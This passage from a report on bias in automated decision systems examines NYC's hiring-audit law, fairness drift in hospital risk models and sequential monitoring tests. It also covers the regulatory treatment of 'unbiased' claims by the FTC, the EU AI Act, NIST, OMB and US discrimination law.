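The law is therefore a useful natural experiment on whether employers publish audits, but not on whether audits reduce discrimination. Testing that would require figures on the same tools from before the law, or from similar employers outside the city, including those that never published anything.

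### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits of particular tools and positions. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Much of the gap between this result and nine ratios out of 386 may come from the unit of counting. If an audit reports 15 independent ratios and each has a 5 percent chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent. The later collection was also larger. All of its low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

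Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a recorded applicants, of whom s were selected, and x other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

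The lower limit assumes that all x people belong to the group and that the tool rejected them, and the upper limit assumes it selected them. Suppose a tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants recorded as belonging to a group, and the most-selected group has a rate of 50 percent, so the published ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants have no recorded group, the group's rate could be anywhere from 30 to 63 percent, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

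By this method, 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The method assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is extreme and won't be true. When the researchers instead assumed that missing applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as recorded applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Some audits had little connection to real applicants. The law allows an auditor to use "test data" if an employer has too few records. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores produce roughly equal results for every group, whatever the tool does. The law also lets employers pool their records, so an employer can publish an audit based on little or none of its own data. The pymetrics study of hiring records showed that pooled figures can hide large gaps at individual jobs.

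Compliance with the yearly requirement was also hard to check. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers or auditors had replaced the earlier report with the new one at the same web address.

### How the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. Rejected candidates can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

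DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the Comptroller's findings. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also tested the city's hotline, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

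The review shows that the low number of complaints was poor evidence of compliance. It does not show how many employers broke the law, because the department and the Comptroller started from audits that employers had chosen to publish. Checking those audits more carefully would not solve the problem of unpublished ones.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with more staff, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

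Outsiders can check the arithmetic in a published audit, as Gerchick and colleagues did when they found selection rates that did not match the counts in the same table. However, they cannot tell whether the data are complete or whether an employer without an audit needed one. They can do some auditing themselves by testing the system, for example by sending matched applications under different names. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), Danaé Metaxa, one of Gerchick's co-authors, describes such work as measuring a system's outputs "without direct access to the internals of that system". Testing hiring software this way takes many applications, and a recruiter's own decisions can obscure what the software did.

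### How fairness changes after release

An annual audit can miss a great deal. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as a model's performance changing differently for different groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for such drift in records of 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals.

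They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict who would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days. They then applied the models to each quarter from 2014 to 2023 and compared results for men and women, and for Black and white patients. Each model had one version that never changed and another with a drift alarm, which compared predictions with outcomes for all patients together and triggered an update when calibration got worse.

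In the unchanged models, the gap in accuracy between men and women grew for all three outcomes. Updating the models had no consistent effect on the gap.

| Predicted outcome | Number of updates | Effect of updating on the growing gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hospital | 6 | Brought it back to near its original size |
| Death | 2 | Slowed its growth |
| Pneumonia | 4 | No detectable effect |

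The pneumonia model also lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but lost more for Black patients. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap between them.

The alarm was not designed to protect small groups. Men accounted for 91 percent of the operations, so a change that affected only women would barely move the overall figures. The models were based on the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator. The College updates its calculator repeatedly but, according to Davis and colleagues, has not considered fairness in deciding when to update or whether an update worked. A developer can therefore keep a promise to maintain its model and still overlook a growing gap between groups.

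Monitoring only the gap between groups would also be a mistake. The pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed. By that measure the model became fairer, but this was unintended levelling down, because calibration improved for neither group.

The study was exploratory. It examined many measures without fully correcting for multiple tests, and it had too few patients from other racial groups to follow them by quarter. The models never guided care, so the results leave out any drift that a model causes by changing how doctors treat people. But the study is good evidence that the results of a fairness test at release can go out of date even when nobody changes the model.

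### Why repeated checks need a different test

Repeated checks produce false alarms, just as testing many slices does. If a lender tests for a gap in approval rates every quarter at the 5 percent level, using new applicants each time, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in three years even if there is never a gap. Adding each quarter's applicants to all the earlier ones makes a false alarm less likely, with a chance of about 19 percent after ten checks, but that chance still approaches 100 percent as the lender keeps checking.

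A sequential test limits the total chance of a false alarm over all the checks. For example, suppose half of the applicants are women. If the lender approves both sexes at the same rate, each approval is equally likely to go to a man or a woman. The lender can then keep a running score:

1. Start at 1.
2. Multiply by 1.1 for each approved man and by 0.9 for each approved woman.
3. Raise an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

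When approval rates are equal, the expected score stays at 1, because 1.1 and 0.9 average to 1. A score that is never negative and has this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The lender can therefore check the score after every approval, for as long as it likes, and the overall risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5 percent.

If women get 45 percent of the approvals (an impact ratio of 0.82), the score reaches 20 after about 600 approvals on average. The score seldom detects very small gaps, and it detects only gaps that favor men. To watch for gaps in both directions, the lender could keep a second score with the multipliers reversed and raise both alarm levels to 40.

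### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Approval rates can be calculated immediately, but error rates can't be calculated until the outcomes are known. Davis and colleagues left out the last three months of 2023 because they needed 30 days after each operation to learn the outcome. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Early outcomes can be misleading. Suppose 10 percent of loans to men and 10 percent of loans to women eventually default, but most of the men's defaults happen in the first year and most of the women's in the second. A check after one year will show a gap that later disappears. The lender should at least compare loans of the same age and say that the result is provisional.

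A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, but it could approve a random few of them to find out. If it lends to a random 30 of 600 women it would otherwise refuse, and 12 repay, it can estimate that 240 of the 600 would have repaid. But the 95 percent interval runs from about 135 to 345, and the lender has made 18 bad loans. A more precise estimate would require more random approvals, and a hospital or a court may not be able to justify such an experiment at all. Most developers will have to monitor selection rates and the outcomes of selected people, and admit that they do not know the false negative rate.

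### A monitoring rule

A large lender could adopt this rule for the next three years:

"Every quarter we will compare the approval rates of men and women among new applicants. We will combine quarters until we have at least 4,000 applicants of each sex, and only then judge the gap. We will publish both approval rates, the number of applicants and an interval for the gap, corrected for 12 checks. Our tolerance is five percentage points."

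With approval rates near 30 percent, the Bonferroni correction gives a margin of about 2.9 percentage points. The rule also needs to include the action the lender will take.

| Measured gap | Interval | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | −1.4 to 4.4 | Publish and continue |
| 4 points | 1.1 to 6.9 | Find the cause and publish it within 60 days |
| 8.5 points | 5.6 to 11.4 | Stop automatic refusals within seven days and have staff review them until the gap is within tolerance |

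The second row applies whenever the interval includes five points, so the lender can't treat an uncertain result as a pass. The third row requires strong evidence because stopping automatic refusals is expensive. The staff may have biases of their own, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did, so the lender should measure their decisions the same way.

A larger minimum sample narrows the margin but delays action. A lender with 1,000 applicants of each sex per quarter would need a year to reach 4,000 of each, and a sudden change could harm people for months before the lender evaluated it. With a minimum of 1,000, the lender could act every quarter, but the margin would be about 5.9 points, which is wider than the tolerance.

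Stopping a model is a realistic option. Davis and colleagues mention a hospital that temporarily disabled a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, early in the coronavirus pandemic after the total number of alerts rose by 43 percent. Deciding when a fairness gap should lead to stopping a model is harder, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists it among the questions that researchers and policymakers still have to answer.

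If the lender publishes the rule in advance, an outsider can notice when a quarter's figures are missing, recalculate the interval from the counts and see whether the rule required action. To check that the counts are true and that the automatic refusals stopped, an independent reviewer would also need access to individual records, which even Meta's outside reviewer did not have.

### When process replaces results

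Critics object that commitments like these let an organization look responsible without treating anyone better. Gerchick and colleagues cite the term "audit washing" for this, and their collection contains examples. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although race or sex was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

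The objection is right about Local Law 144, since an employer can find an impact ratio of 0.5, publish it, change nothing and still comply. Publication was supposed to put pressure on employers by informing job seekers, but the students who searched for the reports found them hard to locate, and none contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

Promising results instead of a process would leave the same problem, because someone still has to choose the data, count the applicants and report the gap. An employer that promised a ratio of at least 0.8 could technically keep its promise by using random scores or leaving out applicants of unknown race. The better remedy is to require the organization to act when the measured figure is bad, as the lender's rule does.

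Employers already seem to withhold bad audits for fear of lawsuits, and a minimum ratio would give them another reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. Before setting a minimum, a city would have to stop employers from making that decision themselves, for instance by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to register it and explain any claim of exemption. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive and keep the old versions available. With both a register and an archive, a missing audit would be evidence that an employer may not have complied.

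## Fairness claims that regulators reject, accept or require

New York's law makes employers publish figures about their hiring tools, however bad the figures are. Other authorities have made controlling bias a legal duty, set conditions for selling AI to the government, and challenged a company that called its software unbiased. In each case, they had to decide what evidence to accept.

### The claim of zero bias

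IntelliVision Technologies sells face recognition software to manufacturers. Some home security systems use it to recognize residents, so a wrong match could give a stranger access. From late 2018 until early 2024, the company's website promised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces".

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, accused IntelliVision of making claims it could not support. Much of the evidence came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests face recognition programs from many developers. NIST reports how often each program mistakes one person for another and how often it fails to recognize someone, broken down by sex and region of birth. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision submitted its software to NIST in 2019, 2022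 and 2023, and the software's error rates differed by both. The complaint does not give the size of the differences.

The FTC also disputed the claim that the software was trained on "millions of faces". IntelliVision had trained it on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images. The company also claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but it was outside the top 100 in a NIST ranking. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* notes that an older version ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of a different NIST test, but these rankings also give the claim little support.

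The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's bias claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It did not have to prove that any gap was unfair, because a seller that advertises a factual claim without evidence breaks the law on deception. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. All five commissioners, from both parties, approved the final order in January 2025.

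### What the order requires

For 20 years, the order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how well its face recognition works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also bars any claim about "lack of bias" unless the company already has "competent and reliable testing" to support it. The order does not require IntelliVision to change its software or keep any gap between groups below a stated size, and it imposes no fine.

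The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines such testing as testing that qualified people conduct and evaluate objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate. IntelliVision must record the results, the method, the number of images used, the number of different people in them, and any technique that altered the images. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results. Each violation could cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement of the settlement.

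The number of people matters because altered copies of a photograph add little evidence. Suppose a company tests 3,100 men and 3,100 women, one image each, and the software fails to recognize 1.0 percent of the men and 1.2 percent of the women. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, so the company can support a claim that the gap in this test population is below one point. If each group's 3,100 images were instead ten variants each of 310 faces, and all the variants of a face succeeded or failed together, the margin of error would grow from 0.5 to about 1.6 points, and the company could no longer support the claim.

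### Who decides what "bias" means

Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chair the following month, supported the case but denied that it defined bias as unequal error rates. His *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) lists other possible definitions, which might depend on the developers' intentions, their diligence in avoiding artificial disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference. He calls the question "open to philosophical and political dispute".

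Ferguson holds the seller responsible for the ambiguity. Because IntelliVision did not specify what it meant by "bias", it had to substantiate its claim under every reasonable interpretation. One of these was equal error rates, which its software did not have.

This test is very hard for a lender to pass. In the first section's example, the lender with equal error rates approved 50 percent of one group and 38 percent of the other, with precision of 80 percent and 63 percent respectively. If that lender advertised "zero bias", a customer who took the phrase to mean equal approval rates or equally reliable approvals would be misled. The lender could support a claim of "equal error rates", within a stated margin.

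Ferguson wrote only for himself, but his reasoning relies on FTC policy statements from 1984 that apply to advertising in general.

### The European duty to examine and mitigate

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements that developers must meet even if no one has complained about their advertising. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit and welfare benefits.

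Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they find. The article does not require them to eliminate bias, and it sets no maximum gap between groups.

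The data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The Commission's summary on the same page describes the data simply as free of errors, without "to the best extent possible", but it has no legal force. A developer therefore does not need perfect data, which would be impossible to achieve for most records of human decisions.

Article 10 also requires developers to address their assumptions about what the data measure. If this rule had covered the US health algorithm that predicted spending, its developer would have had to consider whether spending was a good measure of patients' need for care.

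#### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Developers cannot compare ethnic groups without some information about ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, allowing developers to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

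The permission now extends to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. It does not require any of them to look for bias. One condition bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, which may make independent audits difficult.

#### When the duties begin

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

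Older systems get more time. If a bank introduces a credit model in November 2027, the duties do not cover it until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they do not change. The study of US veterans' hospitals found that gaps between groups can grow while a model stays the same, a problem that the exemption for unchanged private systems does not address.

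### What the draft European standard would add

Article 10 does not explain how to test for bias, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to fill in the details. Their draft, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, says it sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. The draft covers bias from design choices in the algorithm as well as bias in the data used to build or assess a system, so a developer would have to examine both. The entry names no fairness metric or maximum gap.

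The draft standard's scope depends partly on what the developer wants. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* described the draft as addressing bias "not intended by the AI provider or AI deployer". DIN later wrote that it "includes" bias unwanted by the provider or deployer according to their specification, so it may also cover other kinds. Under the narrower wording, a health system that had deliberately chosen to predict spending might argue that the resulting gap was intended and so outside the standard. Article 10 contains no exception for intended bias.

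Once the standard is finished, a developer that follows it can be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The presumption begins only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, and the EU has not yet cited the bias standard. The companion standard on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026, after 1,288 comments, and reached the Official Journal in October. If comments on the bias draft close in January 2027 and the remaining steps take as long as they did for the companion standard, developers will have less than two months between the bias standard's publication and the first high-risk duties.

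Critics object to who makes these choices. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, argues that the standard's interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means, and that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in late November for more openness in how the standards bodies work. The defense of this arrangement is that legislators cannot write a separate test for every type of system, and that one fixed metric would fit some uses badly.

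### Managing bias instead of eliminating it

NIST, whose tests undermined IntelliVision's claim, states in its 2022 guidance on bias in AI, by Reva Schwartz and colleagues, that zero risk of bias is unattainable and that organizations should identify, measure, manage and reduce bias. It traces bias to institutions and human judgment as well as data and algorithms, so correcting a dataset cannot remove all of it.

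NIST's voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks recommends that organizations evaluate fairness and document the results, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Danish Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends managing unwanted biases instead of trying to eliminate all bias.

This position is consistent with the proofs and experiments in earlier sections, but it gives a customer little protection on its own. An organization could measure a large gap, record it and call it managed. The customer still has to ask the organization to specify the largest acceptable gap and what happens when that limit is exceeded.

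### "Unbiased AI" in federal procurement

"Unbiased" has a different meaning in US government purchasing. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order counts "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it is meant to exclude (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025).

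The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, turned the principles into contract rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from a seller: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for the methods and results of the seller's own bias tests, such as a test that compares a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics.

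The rules set no minimum score for models. They forbid developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A developer could therefore comply partly by disclosing such judgments. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

A critique in Lawfare objects, correctly, that sellers evaluate themselves: the seller or the developer supplies all the minimum documents. Its claim that existing contracts get "a free pass" is too strong, because OMB tells agencies to add the requirements to those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB renews them.

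Neutrality between viewpoints differs from equal treatment of groups, so a seller could meet these requirements without comparing how its model treats men and women.

### US discrimination law and the dispute over "unbiased"

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, US law can forbid a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by recipients of federal funds. The order did not repeal the statutes, and individuals can still sue. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge let a nationwide age discrimination case over Workday's hiring software go forward. Colorado took the opposite approach. Its 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI to take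 reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. In August 2025 the state legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while arguments over its content continued, so a company should check the current text before relying on these duties.

An executive order of December 2025 singled out Colorado's law on the grounds that it might force models to produce false results to avoid different effects on protected groups. On this view, a model is unbiased if it reports the facts accurately, and adjusting it to equalize results introduces bias. Ferguson's list of definitions includes the related idea that a disparity may reflect an underlying reality.

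Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that the recorded facts may be wrong, as arrest records can be, or may result from earlier discrimination. They also point out that under the doctrine an organization must justify a practice that excludes one group more than another, but does not have to produce equal results.

Better data could show whether particular records are wrong, but it could not settle whether an accurately recorded gap is justified, as in the case of Amazon's delivery zones.

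### Outcomes, process and liability

Most of these rules demand a process. They differ in whom they bind and whose evidence they accept.

| Rule | Applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FTC order | IntelliVision | Objective tests by qualified people, with records of contrary results |
| Article 10 of the AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Technical documentation, which most developers of hiring and credit systems assess themselves |
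| NIST framework | Anyone who chooses to follow it | The organization's own measurements and records |
| OMB rules | Sellers of language models to federal agencies | Sellers' documents and, on request, their own bias tests |

Of the arrangements this report has covered, only Meta's housing settlement set numerical targets for results. New York's hiring law requires employers to publish their results but doesn't require them to meet a target. Discrimination law also judges results, but usually without a fixed number, and it lets an organization try to justify them.

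Documented testing protects a company well against a charge of deception if the company tests before it advertises and claims no more than the tests show. It gives weaker protection against a charge of discrimination. For example, an employer's records might show that its hiring model has an impact ratio of 0.70 and that an equally accurate alternative has a ratio of 0.90. These records help the employer's defense if it adopted the alternative. But if it kept the first model, they help a rejected applicant, who can win a US employment case by showing that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

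In Europe, a developer that follows a standard under the AI Act is presumed to meet only the Act's own requirements. Equality bodies can still apply discrimination law, and the Act lets them obtain the developer's documentation when their work requires it. Napolitano describes how the Dutch human rights institute and France's equality regulator found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into who saw the ads.

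Colorado's 2024 law offered more protection. It presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out the required assessments and gave the required notices. It also gave a defense to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves, if they followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. Protections like these give companies a reason to look for problems. Without them, a company may decide not testing is safer, unless failing to test is itself a violation, as it will be for high-risk systems under Article 10.
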